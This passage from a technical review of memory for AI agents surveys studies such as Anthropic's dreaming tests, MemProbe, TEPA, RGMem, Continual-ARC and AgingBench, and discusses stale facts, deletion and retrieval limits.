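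Anthropic then ran a dreaming pass on the folder containing the mistake. Claude compared its notes with the transcripts, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected folder, it walked straight back to Mt. Moon and reached Cerulean City, the next town. With the uncorrected folder, it fell off the ledge three times, wrote that it should stop before it looped again, and retreated to an earlier town when an automatic reply told it to go on. It did not reach Cerulean City before the run ended.

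This is a better test than the comparison of badges because the same model continued from the same folder with and without dreaming, but it covers only one error in one game. The method also depends on the transcripts containing the truth. They did here, since Claude had seen where the Center was. If it had drawn a wrong conclusion from a bad test or a lying customer, the logs might have supported the false note.

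### A wiki of company documents

Dreaming can also build new notes from old material. Anthropic tested this on the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it bought in May 2026, which comprised about 350,000 files and about 420 million tokens. Over a series of sessions, Opus 5 agents explored the files, wrote and linked wiki pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the originals. Each session continued from the one before, and the agents coordinated through a shared log. Anthropic then asked Claude 25 questions about the company and measured the share of grading criteria its answers met.

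The wiki improved slowly. Using only the wiki, Claude met 13% of the criteria after two sessions of dreaming and 48% after 128, still below the 53% it reached with only a search tool. With both, it met 54% using the early wiki and 61% using the final one, so nearly all of the eight-point gain over search alone came from the later sessions. On 25 questions, eight points is roughly two questions' worth of criteria, so a repeat with other questions could give a noticeably different figure.

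With search and the wiki, Claude also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than with search alone. Whether dreaming saves tokens overall depends on how many questions people ask. If each of the 128 sessions used 500,000 tokens, for example, the wiki would need to answer about 3,200 questions to save as many tokens as it took to build. The wiki also could not cover everything unless each session read more than three million tokens.

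The wiki gave mixed results on legal documents. Anthropic used merger files with Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work in which the model writes briefs that a grader scores against a checklist. On 24 questions about mergers, more than half of which required information from several documents, Claude scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone. On another task, Claude could find most of the graded points by searching a single file, and the wiki gave no clear advantage. On a third, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 KB into a wiki of 68 pages and 203 KB, copying out the material without abstracting anything from it.

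The instructions for building the wiki also mattered. In a simulated acquisition, the brief had to describe the terms of a set of contracts. Several agents wrote to one shared table of terms at the same time, overwrote each other's entries and left clauses out. A brief based on this wiki covered 41 of the 57 scored facts (72%). Anthropic then had Claude study the failures, revise its instructions and rebuild the wiki. This time one agent wrote a page for each contract and quoted the clauses word for word, and the brief covered more of the facts. Because Claude based the revisions on its failures in this task, the improvement may not carry over to other contracts. The changes also brought the wiki closer to the original text, as critics of summaries would have advised.

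### The case for raw logs

*The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) applies the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" to memory. Sutton argued that general methods such as search and learning beat systems built on human knowledge of a field. At Hatchery, Kumar gave an agent its complete event log, which it could search or query in SQL. He reports that this agent matched or beat specialised systems on all the major memory benchmarks, that it did better with stronger models, and that dreaming added nothing over the logs when the model was strong.

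His explanation is that a system like Mem0, which keeps only extracted facts, discards the rest before anyone knows what the question will be, while an agent that searches the log chooses what to use after reading the question. If an auditor asks the invoice agent how much Brandt charged for fuel over the whole year, the rule about surcharges doesn't help, but the log contains every amount.

Studies by other groups support much of this. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers based mostly at universities, tested 11 memory systems on three benchmarks with three models. According to its project page, 90 of the 99 results were worse than those of a plain similarity search over the raw history. The study then compared each system with that search question by question. It counted the questions that only the memory system answered correctly as the system's benefit,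 those that only the search answered correctly as its "tax", and the difference as its net value. A system can therefore help on many questions and still leave the agent worse off overall.

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) attributes part of the loss to the writing stage. Searching the raw history and then reranking the results scored highest in six of seven settings on long-conversation benchmarks. Its lead over the best dedicated memory system ranged from 0.13 to 5.53 points, so some of these wins were trivial. In a more telling test, the model had access to the whole rewritten store but still answered less accurately than it did from the original evidence, so better search could not have closed the gap.

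A log does not need an elaborate index either. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) kept the agent's history in a plain text file and gave the agent a tool that finds exact character patterns. The agent scored 95–97% on a test of recall over long streams, compared with at most 21% for methods that discarded or summarised old material. On research sessions with several questions, it beat a summarising method by only 8.8 points. Yang and colleagues had trained the 9-billion-parameter model to work this way, so its weights were not frozen in the sense that matters to most operators. A strong model may search well without such training, as Kumar reports, but Yang and colleagues' results do not demonstrate it.

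These benchmarks mostly test whether an agent can find something in its past, while *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) also tests whether the agent can act on what it finds. The paper first shows that a deliberately simple memory, which stores notes on blocks of conversation and searches them by keyword and meaning, matches the best earlier systems on two standard recall tests. It then sets 100 scenarios in which the agent must apply a remembered rule or pattern that the request never mentions. A system that extracts single facts did best at applying rules. The simple memory did best at continuing a pattern from examples, because the fact extractor had discarded the form of the examples. On rules, the simple memory retrieved the right one, but the model did not act on it until the harness displayed it more prominently.

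That last result favours notes in at least one respect. An agent may fail to apply a rule buried in a long log, even when the log is in its context, while a short, explicit statement of the rule is harder to overlook.

### Past transcripts in software work

A programmer who writes as theahura was more pessimistic about logs in a 2026 post in *Agentics*. He found that agents that could search their previous transcripts did no better on software tasks than agents that could not, as long as the agents had other forms of context. Automatically extracting lessons from the transcripts did not help much either, unless a person was involved. His company had built a product on the opposite belief, so he had a commercial reason to find a benefit, which makes the negative result more credible. However, the post summarizes his experience and does not report a controlled experiment that others could repeat.

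Other developers do see agents relearning the same things. Dolezal (2026), in *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, examined 107 coding sessions on an open-source toolkit and found 68 facts that recurred across different tasks. In 59 of the sessions, agents discovered the same build requirement. Their tests failed because a package was present but its compiled version was missing. Dolezal works for Dosu, which sells shared memory for agents, and his figures don't measure how much time a memory would have saved. He also reports that the saved pages contained wrong file paths and a claim that its cited source did not support.

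The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. An agent that learned about the missing package separately in 59 sessions could instead have read one line about it at the start of each. Searching old transcripts would help much less, because an agent has no reason to search for a build problem until its tests have failed, and by then the error message may be enough. The agent can get much of the other information in a transcript, such as what the code does now, by reading the code.

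### Whether the findings conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from how much the agent can see without its memory. The answer to a question about an old conversation exists only in that conversation, so discarding any of it may discard the answer, and raw logs do well. In a code repository or in Pokémon, the agent can observe most of the current state, and old records of it are often redundant or out of date. This explains why Fable 5 saves only what the game does not display, and it also explains theahura's finding.

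The Pokémon experiment does not contradict Kumar either, because Anthropic did not include an agent that searched its logs instead of reading notes. Such an agent might have found the Pokémon Center's true position. But the transcripts also contained Claude's own mistaken statements about it, and an agent that believes it is on the right side of the mountain has little reason to search. Dreaming checks the notes whether or not the agent doubts them, an advantage that direct-question tests would not measure.

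The findings conflict on whether a strong model gains anything from consolidation when it can already search the originals. Anthropic found gains of 8 and 14 points with the wiki, and Kumar found none from dreaming. Anthropic's gains came from large collections or from questions that drew on several documents, and its tests found no clear gain where one file held the answer. Benchmarks that mostly ask for facts from past conversations are closer to the single-file case. Neither result settles what happens when an agent works through thousands of related tasks.

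Both companies also have something to sell. Anthropic charges for the use of its models, which dreaming increases, and Hatchery runs a developer console and recommends its own memory design. The two designs are similar, since Kumar proposes "a hierarchy of derived views over an immutable event log", and Anthropic's notes and wiki are derived views over transcripts that it keeps. An operator who follows either should keep the raw logs. Notes prepared in advance make sense for information that many sessions will need, such as the build step that Dolezal's agents rediscovered 59 times, and searching the log suits questions that nobody could have predicted.

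## When remembered facts change: MemProbe and TEPA

Some of what an agent stores will eventually stop being true, whether it keeps raw logs or edited notes. Suppose an online shop's agent has stored that a customer lives at 14 Mill Lane. In May she writes that she has moved to 3 Harbour Street. In June the agent finds a marketing list from another company that gives her address as 40 Park Road. The agent should accept the May change but not the June one. By then neither the oldest address nor the newest is right, so it can't decide by age alone. It should also remember Mill Lane, in case she asks about a parcel that went there in April.

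An agent can give the correct current address because it weighed the evidence or because it happened to keep the right record, and a benchmark that scores only that answer can't distinguish the two. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) describes MemProbe, which scores weighing evidence and keeping the right record separately.

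### Four experiments from psychology

MemProbe tests memory systems the way psychologists test people's memory, by controlling what they learn and then asking questions instead of inspecting the memory directly. It uses 56 invented histories of about 22 sessions each, on topics such as a user's gym, a project deadline or the port number a program uses. In each history, the system receives a fact, then a lot of unrelated conversation, then a challenge to the fact. Half of the challenges are valid updates and half are not, so a system that always updates fails as often as one that never does.

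The challenges follow four lines of research on human memory. In 1950s studies of interference, people learned to pair one word with another, then learned a new partner for the first word. Some kept giving the old partner, and others gave the new one even when asked for the old one. The MemProbe version has an established fact, a valid update and a later distractor, such as a different customer's address.

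The second experiment draws on research on misinformation. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. People estimated higher speeds when the question used the word "smashed" instead of "hit". MemProbe varies the source that reports the change, which may be the user, a reliable tool, a tool with old data, or the assistant itself, by mistake.

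The third experiment varies how often the system has seen the original fact. If ten deliveries have confirmed an address, a rumour should not make the system change it, but a message from the customer should. The fourth draws on reconsolidation, the finding that recalling a memory can make it easier to change for a while. In these histories, someone mentions the old fact just before weak evidence against it arrives. The mention should not make the system more likely to accept that evidence.

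Across the six memory systems that Ding and Wu tested, scores on any two experiments had a correlation above 0.85. The four experiments are therefore better treated as different ways of producing a challenge than as measures of separate abilities. The kind of question matters more than the experiment. After each history, the system answers questions about some of the following: the current value, the earlier value, whether anything changed, who reported it, what became of a conflicting value, and the order of events.

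### Scoring plasticity and stability

Plasticity in MemProbe is the share of questions a system gets right in histories with a valid update. Stability is the share it gets right in histories where it should keep the original fact. The balance score is their harmonic mean:

balance = 2 · plasticity · stability / (plasticity + stability)

Balance is the harmonic mean of plasticity and stability, so it stays close to the lower score. A system that scored 100 on one measure and 0 on the other would have an ordinary average of 50 but a balance of 0. Mem0, which stores extracted facts, scored 28.6 for plasticity and 54.5 for stability, so its balance is 2 × 28.6 × 54.5 / (28.6 + 54.5) = 37.5. A-MEM, which keeps notes and links related ones, scored 91.1 and 85.7, for a balance of 88.3.

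| System | What it keeps | Plasticity | Stability | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 91.1 | 85.7 | 88.3 |
| Cognee | A graph of facts plus similarity search | 75.0 | 88.4 | 81.1 |
| LangMem | Extracted and merged memories | 63.4 | 67.0 | 65.1 |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts with dates | 58.9 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| MemoryOS | Short-, medium- and long-term stores | 54.5 | 66.1 | 59.7 |
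| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 28.6 | 54.5 | 37.5 |

The plasticity and stability columns put the systems in almost the same order, so plasticity does not always come at the expense of stability. Only A-MEM and Cognee swap places, and Cognee's lead in stability is three questions out of 112.

The scoring partly explains this. Both measures include questions about sources and the order of events, so a system that loses those details scores poorly on both. Mem0 may have recorded the new value but lost track of who supplied it, so its low plasticity doesn't prove that it kept relying on old facts.

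The trade-off is clearer between Graphiti and LangMem, whose overall accuracy is statistically indistinguishable. Graphiti gave the earlier value correctly 96.4% of the time and the current value 66.1%, compared with 67.9% and 80.4% for LangMem. LangMem would better suit a shop that mostly ships parcels, while Graphiti would better suit one that mostly handles disputes about old orders.

### Losing track of who said it

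An agent with two addresses on record can't choose well between them unless it knows that one came from the customer and the other from a bought list. Every system scored far lower on questions about sources than on questions about the current value. Even a model that read the complete history answered only 66.1% of the questions about sources and conflicting reports correctly. Cognee and A-MEM each scored 64.5%, Graphiti 41.9% and Mem0 17.7%.

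Ding and Wu read every wrong answer about a source and checked whether the stored memory still contained that source. For each system, there were between six and nine errors in which the model overlooked a source that was still in memory. The number of errors in which the system had dropped the source ranged from one for Cognee and two for A-MEM to 20 for Mem0, and was highest for the systems that compressed their records most.

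This helps explain why A-MEM's overall accuracy of 88.4% almost equals the 88.8% of the model with the full history. Each history has 22 sessions, so a system can keep most of the text. MemProbe also starts each history with an empty store, so its results don't show how A-MEM would perform with thousands of customers.

Plain similarity search did much worse, at 68.3%, mostly because of 12 histories that spread the update over two sessions. For example, a customer might mention in one conversation that she is moving and give the new address a week later. The search found the current value in only one of the 12 histories. Adding the session order to the results did not help. When the model received exactly the relevant sessions, it got 11 of the 12 right, so the problem was the search.

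On a second set of 40 histories, with new topics and a different model writing the dialogue, A-MEM again ranked first (95.5%) and Mem0 last (42.8%). MemoryOS moved from fifth place to third, so the middle of the ranking depends on which histories are used.

### When memory does worse than none

MemProbe tests an agent's answers to questions, and a wrong answer can be corrected. An agent that acts on an outdated record might send a parcel to an old address, which is harder to undo. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the right action changes without warning, which machine learning researchers call concept drift. Each run has 160 tasks in four phases of 40. The agent has to pick a tool for each kind of task, and at first the same tool keeps working. In the third phase, called the full reversal, a different tool is right, and nothing in the task description reveals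 the change. The table gives the share of tasks solved in that phase, averaged over 50 runs.

| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keeps every record active | 0.210 |
| Keeps the latest successful record | 0.210 |
| None | 0.309 |
| Clears everything after a failure | 0.796 |
| Clears everything at the moment of the change | 0.812 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

The agent without memory chose a tool anew each time and was sometimes right. The agents that kept their records followed the old advice and kept failing. Keeping the latest record did not help because in this test that method saved only successes. After the reversal the old tool never succeeded, so no new record replaced the old one, which kept the agent from trying other tools.

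Zhou and colleagues measure the damage with a pollution index:

pollution = (success without memory − success with memory) / success without memory

Here it is about 0.32, so outdated records made the agent lose roughly a third of the successes it would have had with no memory. According to the paper, an agent must do worse with memory than without it when the chance that the model reads an outdated record, multiplied by the chance that it then follows it, exceeds the benefit from records that still hold. For example, if the model reads an outdated record in 80% of tasks and follows it half the time, it loses 40 tasks in 100, and its valid records would have to win back more than 40 for memory to help.

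The same pattern appeared when agents ran real programs on data files. Agents that kept their records scored 0.203, those without memory scored 0.298, and those with TEPA scored 0.950. But in both tests a fixed procedure chose the tools, without a language model. A language model might read an error message and try something else, so most real agents probably wouldn't fall as far as 0.21.

### How TEPA retires a record

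In TEPA each record has a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value, which is the current claim. For the shop, the key might be this customer's delivery address and the value 14 Mill Lane. The record also has a count of observations that agree with it (s) and a count of those that contradict it (f). The harness scores it by

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

so a new record with no evidence starts at 0.5. Twenty successful deliveries to Mill Lane would raise q to 21/22, or 0.95.

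TEPA retires a record if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would take far too long to retire a well-established record. The Mill Lane record, for example, would need 49 contradictions. So TEPA also retires a record if there are at least three recent results and fewer than 34% of them agree with it. With three results, two contradictions are enough. A new value becomes a candidate after three supporting observations and active once its own score reaches 0.6. TEPA moves the old record to an archive that operators can read but the model can't, and can restore it if the old value becomes right again.

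When Zhou and colleagues switched off this retirement step, success after the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.211. With the step on, TEPA failed about two of 40 tasks and even beat a method that cleared its memory at exactly the right moment and then had to find the new tool by trial and error. TEPA probably did better because the evidence it collects after each task pointed to the new tool even when the agent had failed. The 0.950 needs some caution because a deployed agent often learns only that something went wrong.

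TEPA also counts observations without weighing their sources. With these settings, two entries from the marketing list could help retire the correct address, while the customer's single message would not be enough to establish it. Counting this way works much better for tools, where every success or failure is good evidence, than for reports from people.

When a language model answers the questions and someone states the change outright, TEPA loses its advantage over a store that keeps only the latest statement. On a benchmark of facts that later statements replace, both scored 0.890, while a store that kept everything active scored 0.583. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored 0.040, below the 0.080 of the store that kept everything. On the longest histories, TEPA got no answers right, while the store that kept everything scored 0.350.

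Results on users' preferences were less impressive too. After a preference reversed, an agent that kept every old preference succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent without memory and 87.2% for a version of TEPA that tried out new records before activating them. Over the whole run, that version did only as well as the agent without memory, so retiring old preferences stopped the memory from doing harm, but the memory had no measurable benefit.

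Finally, TEPA relies on keys to recognise that two records concern the same thing. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, success after the reversal fell to 0.777. Keys are easy to define for addresses and tool settings, but much harder to define for a remark such as "she'd rather not deal with couriers any more".

### Facts that change fast and summaries that change slowly

Another approach updates different kinds of memory at different rates. *RGMem* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for chat assistants that keeps single facts at the bottom level and summaries of the user's habits and traits above them. The design borrows from the renormalization group, a method in physics for describing a system at larger scales by averaging over small details. The system stores each new fact immediately, but it revises a summary of a habit only after three new facts bear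 on that habit, and a summary of a broader trait only after still more.

RGMem splits its summary of each trait into the dominant pattern and the exceptions. If a user logs dozens of weight-training sessions and then mentions a back injury, a single undivided summary would probably still describe a keen weightlifter. RGMem records the lifting as the pattern and the injury as an exception, so the assistant can recommend gentler exercise. On part of PersonaMem, a multiple-choice test about users whose preferences change, RGMem answered 74.11% of questions about the latest preference correctly, compared with 52.58% when it wrote a single undivided summary.

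Tian and colleagues claim that this design "effectively breaks the conventional stability–plasticity constraint". As evidence, they compare recall of facts, which measures stability, with knowledge of the latest preference, which measures plasticity. They write that most rival systems lie on a frontier, where a system can improve on one measure only by giving up some of the other.

| System | Facts, GPT-4o-mini | Latest preference, GPT-4o-mini | Facts, GPT-4.1 | Latest preference, GPT-4.1 |
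|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory system | 55.3 | 34.3 | 64.8 | 51.6 |
| A-Mem | 59.8 | 53.3 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| LangMem | 64.8 | 58.1 | 77.8 | 70.6 |
| Mem0 | 69.6 | 68.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 |
| MemoryOS | 72.6 | 64.7 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| RGMem | 77.1 | 75.5 | 88.6 | 85.1 |

There is hardly any frontier in these results. With GPT-4o-mini, only Mem0 and MemoryOS trade off, each scoring higher than the other on one measure, and both beat the remaining rivals on both measures. With GPT-4.1, the only such pair is Mem0 and A-Mem. RGMem does better than its rivals, but there was no general limit for it to break. Fact recall is also a weak test of stability because it doesn't check whether the system resists a false report.

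The table's results also differ from MemProbe's, in which A-Mem came first and Mem0 came last by a wide margin. Here Mem0 beats A-Mem on both measures with the smaller model. The two tests used different models and material, so neither ranking is a fixed property of the systems.

RGMem still faces this trade-off. It worked best when three new facts triggered a change to a summary. With a lower threshold, passing remarks altered the user's profile, and with a higher one, real changes took too long to register. In another test, the user's tastes began to drift slowly after turn 763 of a conversation. The protection against noise kept the profile close to the old one until turn 1,157, nearly 400 turns later, and the profile then changed within about 70 turns. When the tastes reversed abruptly, the change took fewer than 200 turns.

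RGMem can balance retention and adaptation differently at each level. While the summary is still out of date, a search can already find the new fact in the lower store. *RoMeRL* (2026) supports the idea with a toy experiment in which every agent had two memory slots. Agents that used one slot for the action with the best long-run record and the other for the latest success balanced retention and adaptation better than agents with two slots of the same kind.

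### Changes that nobody reports

All these methods depend on some sign that a fact has changed. If the customer moves without telling the shop, no record contradicts the Harbour Street address until a parcel comes back. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) argues that an agent can then confirm a record only by checking the live environment just before using it. The database migration in CL-BENCH included a change of this kind, since an old price column still returned answers.

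Checking a record takes time and money, so the paper treats it as a choice among trusting the record, verifying it and working the problem out again. The right choice depends on how much harm an outdated record could do. A question-answering system that relies on one gives a wrong answer, but an agent that acts on one can send a payment to the wrong place. A shop might reasonably trust a stored address when mailing a catalogue but ask the customer to confirm it before shipping a laptop.

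However, agents do not always use what they find. *Experience Rot* (2026) keeps an agent's experience fixed and changes the environment to see whether the agent checks the experience before reusing it. It cites earlier work in which agents rarely acted on useful information they came across. In that work, their success rate rose from 55.88% to 76.25% when the same information was in the task prompt. A harness that performs the check itself and puts the result in the prompt should therefore be safer than one that relies on the model to check and then use what it finds.

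It can also help to store the change itself. In *EvoArena* (2026), an agent solves successive versions of a task that keep most of the old procedure but change something decisive, such as a file's location. The agent's memory records what differed between versions. This memory produced a gain of 5.3% when the agent paid close attention to the changed requirement and 2.1% when it did not.

### Deleting a fact and undoing its effects

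Retiring a record stops the agent from using it, but a customer may want the shop to erase it. Her old address may also be in the raw logs, a summary of her account, the embedding of that summary and a skill that uses her order as an example. Ding and colleagues, in their survey of agents that keep state between tasks, point out that most systems delete information in one form and leave it in the others. Some only rank old records lower, so the right query can still retrieve them.

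When one fact changes, memory systems seldom update the facts that depend on it, either. On MEME, a benchmark by Jung and colleagues (2026) that the survey cites, memory systems passed 3% of one kind of task about these dependent facts and 1% of another. People may also not know what to ask for. The survey also cites an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, in which the systems had written 96% without the user's explicit approval.

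The harness can find every copy only if it has recorded what it derived from what, and a loose summary loses that record. According to the survey, Kwon (2026) found that a memory that keeps an outdated conclusion but loses its source is worse than an empty one, because the agent repeats the conclusion confidently and no longer has the source to correct it. Saving the source before any conclusion fixed the problem.

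Some designs write every change to a log that nobody can alter, which helps auditors but makes deletion impossible. An operator who keeps raw logs to check the agent's notes, as both Anthropic and Hatchery recommend, needs a way to remove one customer's details from those logs.

Ding and colleagues labeled 435 works, mostly papers on agents, by the operations they cover. Of these, 269 cover retrieving stored state and 200 cover writing it, but only 66 cover forgetting and 27 cover rollback, which means undoing the effects of a bad record. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes. Most of the survey's searches targeted work on permissions, deletion and recovery, so the imbalance is probably not due to how the survey searched. The share of works that cover forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. But these are counts of papers,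 and products may be ahead of them. Claude Managed Agents, for example, already lets developers roll back changes to memory.

That covers only the easiest of the three things the survey counts together. Suppose the shop's agent accepted the Park Road address after all. Restoring Harbour Street in the store takes a moment. Reversing a half-finished process, such as an order with a printed label but no courier yet, takes a set of cancelling steps. If the parcel has already arrived at Park Road, changing the agent's memory won't bring it back, and the shop has to send another or pay for the loss.

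Restoring an agent to an earlier point can cause new damage, because the model usually words its next requests slightly differently. An outside service may then treat a repeated payment as new and charge the customer twice. The harness can avoid this by recording each irreversible action with its result and, after a restore, returning the recorded result to the model instead of sending the request again.

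## When the store grows: retrieval limits and the case for weight updates

An agent that checks 40 invoices a day gets through about 10,000 in a working year. Most of the tests described so far stop after a few hundred tasks, while the store is still small. The context stays the same size as the store grows, so the agent can read a smaller and smaller share of its records at once. Better search may make up for that, but if it can't, some of what the agent learns will have to go into the weights.

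### Puzzles that return

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measured how well an agent reuses a rule when the same kind of puzzle returns, using puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the easiest of the three ARC-AGI editions. In each puzzle, a hidden rule turns one grid into another, and the agent has to infer it from worked examples. A generator makes a new grid every time a rule returns, so the agent can reuse the rule but not an old answer.

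The stream has 200 puzzles built from 25 rules, eight for each rule. At most four rules are active at a time. A rule typically supplies about three puzzles, then is inactive for about 30 puzzles before it can return. New rules keep appearing until about halfway through the stream.

The agent sees the grid and a label that identifies the rule. It can submit an answer and learn only whether it is right, or it can request a worked example. Each wrong answer and each example adds one penalty point, with a limit of eight of each, and a puzzle that the agent never solves adds the full 16. An agent that remembers the rule and applies it correctly gets no penalty points.

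The baseline is the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle. Lenton and colleagues calculate

share learned = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

where U₀ is the average share of the budget that the wiped agent uses and U is the share that the agent with memory uses. U* belongs to an imaginary agent with perfect memory, which pays the wiped agent's price the first time it meets a rule and nothing after that. Suppose the wiped agent uses 24% of the budget. Perfect memory would use about 3%, because only 25 of the 200 puzzles are first meetings. An agent that uses 13.5% has then learned half of what memory could have taught it.

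After the stream, the researchers freeze the agent's memory and test the agent on two sets of 100 puzzles. One set has new grids for the 25 familiar rules, and the other has rules the agent has never seen.

Most of the experiments used prime-agent, a harness that can save notes, functions and skills for later sessions. With GLM-5.3 Flash as the backbone, the agent spent 25% less on familiar rules than it did with its memory wiped, averaged over three runs, but saved nothing measurable on new ones. A much simpler method saved 44% against its own wiped baseline by storing the examples the agent had bought and showing them again for free when the rule returned.

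The agent's store held 106 entries, including a description in words of the rule for each of the 25 tasks. But the harness listed at most six entries at the start of a session, cut each one off after a few lines, and chose them before it revealed the puzzle. On 154 of the 175 returns, the store already described the rule, but the list included it on only 40 of those.

| Situation when a rule returned | Examples bought per puzzle | Budget used |
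|---|---|---|
| Rule in the store and on the list (40 returns) | 0.88 | 10.6% |
| Rule in the store but not on the list (114 returns) | 2.11 | 23.7% |
| Memory wiped | 2.29 | 24.7% |

This is functional forgetting again. When the list left out the rule, the agent paid almost as much as it would have with no memory. The agent could have searched the store itself, but it searched or opened it on only 43 of the 154 returns.

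A better harness would have fixed this, because the label makes an exact lookup possible. Lenton and colleagues also built a program library that stores one tested program per label and runs it first when the label appears again. The library saved 81%, and prime-agent saved 74% when they told it to follow the same procedure with its own tools. An invoice agent could use the supplier's name as the label, but customer complaints don't come with one.

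Two other harnesses, hermes-agent and openclaw, failed for different reasons when Lenton and colleagues ran them with GPT-6 Luna. hermes-agent loaded its skills on almost every return, but they mostly held general advice. openclaw's scheduled consolidation pass promotes a memory only after the agent's own searches have recalled it three times with three different queries, and no memory ever qualified. Even prime-agent kept nothing with GPT-6 Luna, because an entry lasts beyond its session only if the agent marks it as global, which it never did in 600 sessions. Some of prime-agent's skills also failed to load in the runs. Lenton's employer builds agent systems, though none of these three.

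LifelongAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark that supplied some of MemRL's tasks, had already tested agents on sequences in which the same skills recur. It was also one of the few early benchmarks that allowed both memory and weight training. But it does not repeat tasks with new inputs, so an agent that goes through the same tasks repeatedly, as MemRL's did, may be recalling answers.

### Similar entries and old values

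Continual-ARC's rules never change and seldom resemble one another. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) generated artificial histories in which facts change and resemble one another. Their benchmark, AgingBench, has six settings, such as project decisions and a user's budget and diet. A history runs for 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens, and ten memory systems answer questions at ten points during it.

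Interference here is the fall in accuracy on facts that are still in memory. Outdated answers are the share of changed facts for which the agent gave an old value. The table gives percentages, with GPT-4o-mini before the slash and the much newer GPT-6 Luna after it.

| Memory | Facts lost | Interference | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search over the raw history | 0 / 0 | 37 / 37 | 57 / 54 |
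| A-Mem | 0 / 0 | 48 / 36 | 72 / 74 |
| Mem0 | 10 / 8 | 29 / 18 | 87 / 35 |
| Notes the model manages itself | 76 / 9 | 17 / 3 | 50 / 6 |
| Notes the model keeps rewriting within a word limit | 88 / 97 | 16 / 17 | 19 / 4 |

A similarity search over the raw history discards nothing, but by session 50 its accuracy on facts that had never changed had fallen by 37 points. The newer model made no difference, because it can't use a passage that the search doesn't return. Suppose the invoice agent needs Brandt's payment terms and the store holds the terms of 60 other hauliers. The search may return three of those instead, and the agent will probably give one of them as Brandt's. In the tests, the agent rarely said it didn't know, though the instructions discouraged this by asking for a bare value.

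The newer model helped a great deal where it also wrote the notes. With Claude Haiku 5.5, self-managed notes lost 1% of the facts, and the other two figures were 3% and 4%. This is strong evidence that a model with frozen weights can remember well over 50 sessions. However, 122,000 tokens would fit in many models' context, so the test doesn't reach the point where notes become too long to read. A-Mem, which ranked first on MemProbe's 22-session histories, is among the worst here.

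Changes also fail to spread to values that depend on them. An agent may know Brandt's current discount but not how often it has changed this year or what it was before. To answer such questions, the agent has to collect every update, and a search for the few best matches seldom returns them all. Systems that retrieve records could hardly count, and even a model with the full history in its context did worse as the number of items grew. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the harness compute and store such values when each update arrives.

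In longer histories of 200 sessions, similarity search did worse once a fact had more versions than the number of passages one search returns. Real work may be harder still. When Zhu and colleagues replaced direct questions with requests that depended on a stored fact, such as a request to email "my gym", every system became less accurate, and most of the wrong replies didn't ask the user for the missing detail.

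### A formula for what memory can do

In *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, Li and colleagues try to describe these limits in general. Their model has four quantities: the experience the agent has had (E), the size of the store (B), the amount it may read for each query (R), and the computing effort spent on writing and upkeep (U). The error ε* is the lowest that any memory method of a given class could reach with those resources. They propose that

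ε* − ε∞ ≈ the largest of a_E·E^(−α_E), a_B·B^(−α_B), a_R·R^(−α_R) and a_U·U^(−α_U)

with each quantity measured relative to a reference amount. Here ε∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited memory, which depends on the model and the kind of task. The constants a set how much each shortage hurts, and the exponents α set how fast extra resources help. The largest term is the bottleneck. If reading is the bottleneck, a bigger store won't help.

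When several shortages are about equally serious, Li and colleagues add the terms instead. One of their illustrations uses

error above the floor = 0.6·B^(−0.55) + 0.4·R^(−0.75)

When the store size B and the reading budget R are both 1, the error is 1.0. Raising B to 16 lowers the error to 0.53, but with R still at 1, no store size can bring it below 0.4. Splitting the same total of 17 into B = 10 and R = 7 lowers the error to 0.26.

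The size of the store an agent needs also depends on what it is learning. Li and colleagues expect the size required for a fixed level of performance to grow as E^ν, where E is the amount of experience. If every lesson is an independent fact, ν is 1, and ten times the experience requires ten times the store. If lessons share rules, ν is smaller. At ν = 0.6, for example, ten times the experience requires only about four times the store.

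The smooth curves in the opening figure are synthetic illustrations, but Li and colleagues also ran tests with a 30-billion-parameter language model that answered questions about long conversations. Raising the reading budget from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved the score by 0.89 points when the store kept an eighth of the history and by 3.82 points when it kept everything. So the benefit of reading more depends on how much is stored, as the theoretical model predicts. But these tests varied only two of the four quantities, over a narrow range, and they measured recall of old conversations, not whether the agent got better at its work.

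A proper test would take agents through a long stream of related tasks and vary each of the four quantities separately by a factor of a hundred or more. Researchers could then estimate the exponents from some of the runs and predict where the others stop improving. The test would also need several memory methods, because the formula describes the best possible one. Mem0 made Li and colleagues' agent worse after 128 dialogues, but that result doesn't refute the formula, since Mem0 may be far from the best method.

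Continual-ARC provides a rough check on the reading term. GLM-5.3 Flash, the teacher, played the whole stream and left its notes and programs for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen saved 34% on familiar rules when it was given a list of six entries per puzzle and instructions on where to find the rest. It saved 64% when Lenton and colleagues put all 71 of the teacher's files, about 89,000 tokens, into its prompt.

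### Long sessions without a reset

More reading doesn't always help, however. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini et al., 2026) compared agents doing ordinary benchmark tasks one after another in a single session with agents doing the same tasks in fresh sessions. A single session contained up to 20 assistant tasks on a simulated phone (GAIA2) or up to 40 software issues from one project (SWE-Bench Pro), and the agent kept its conversation and files throughout.

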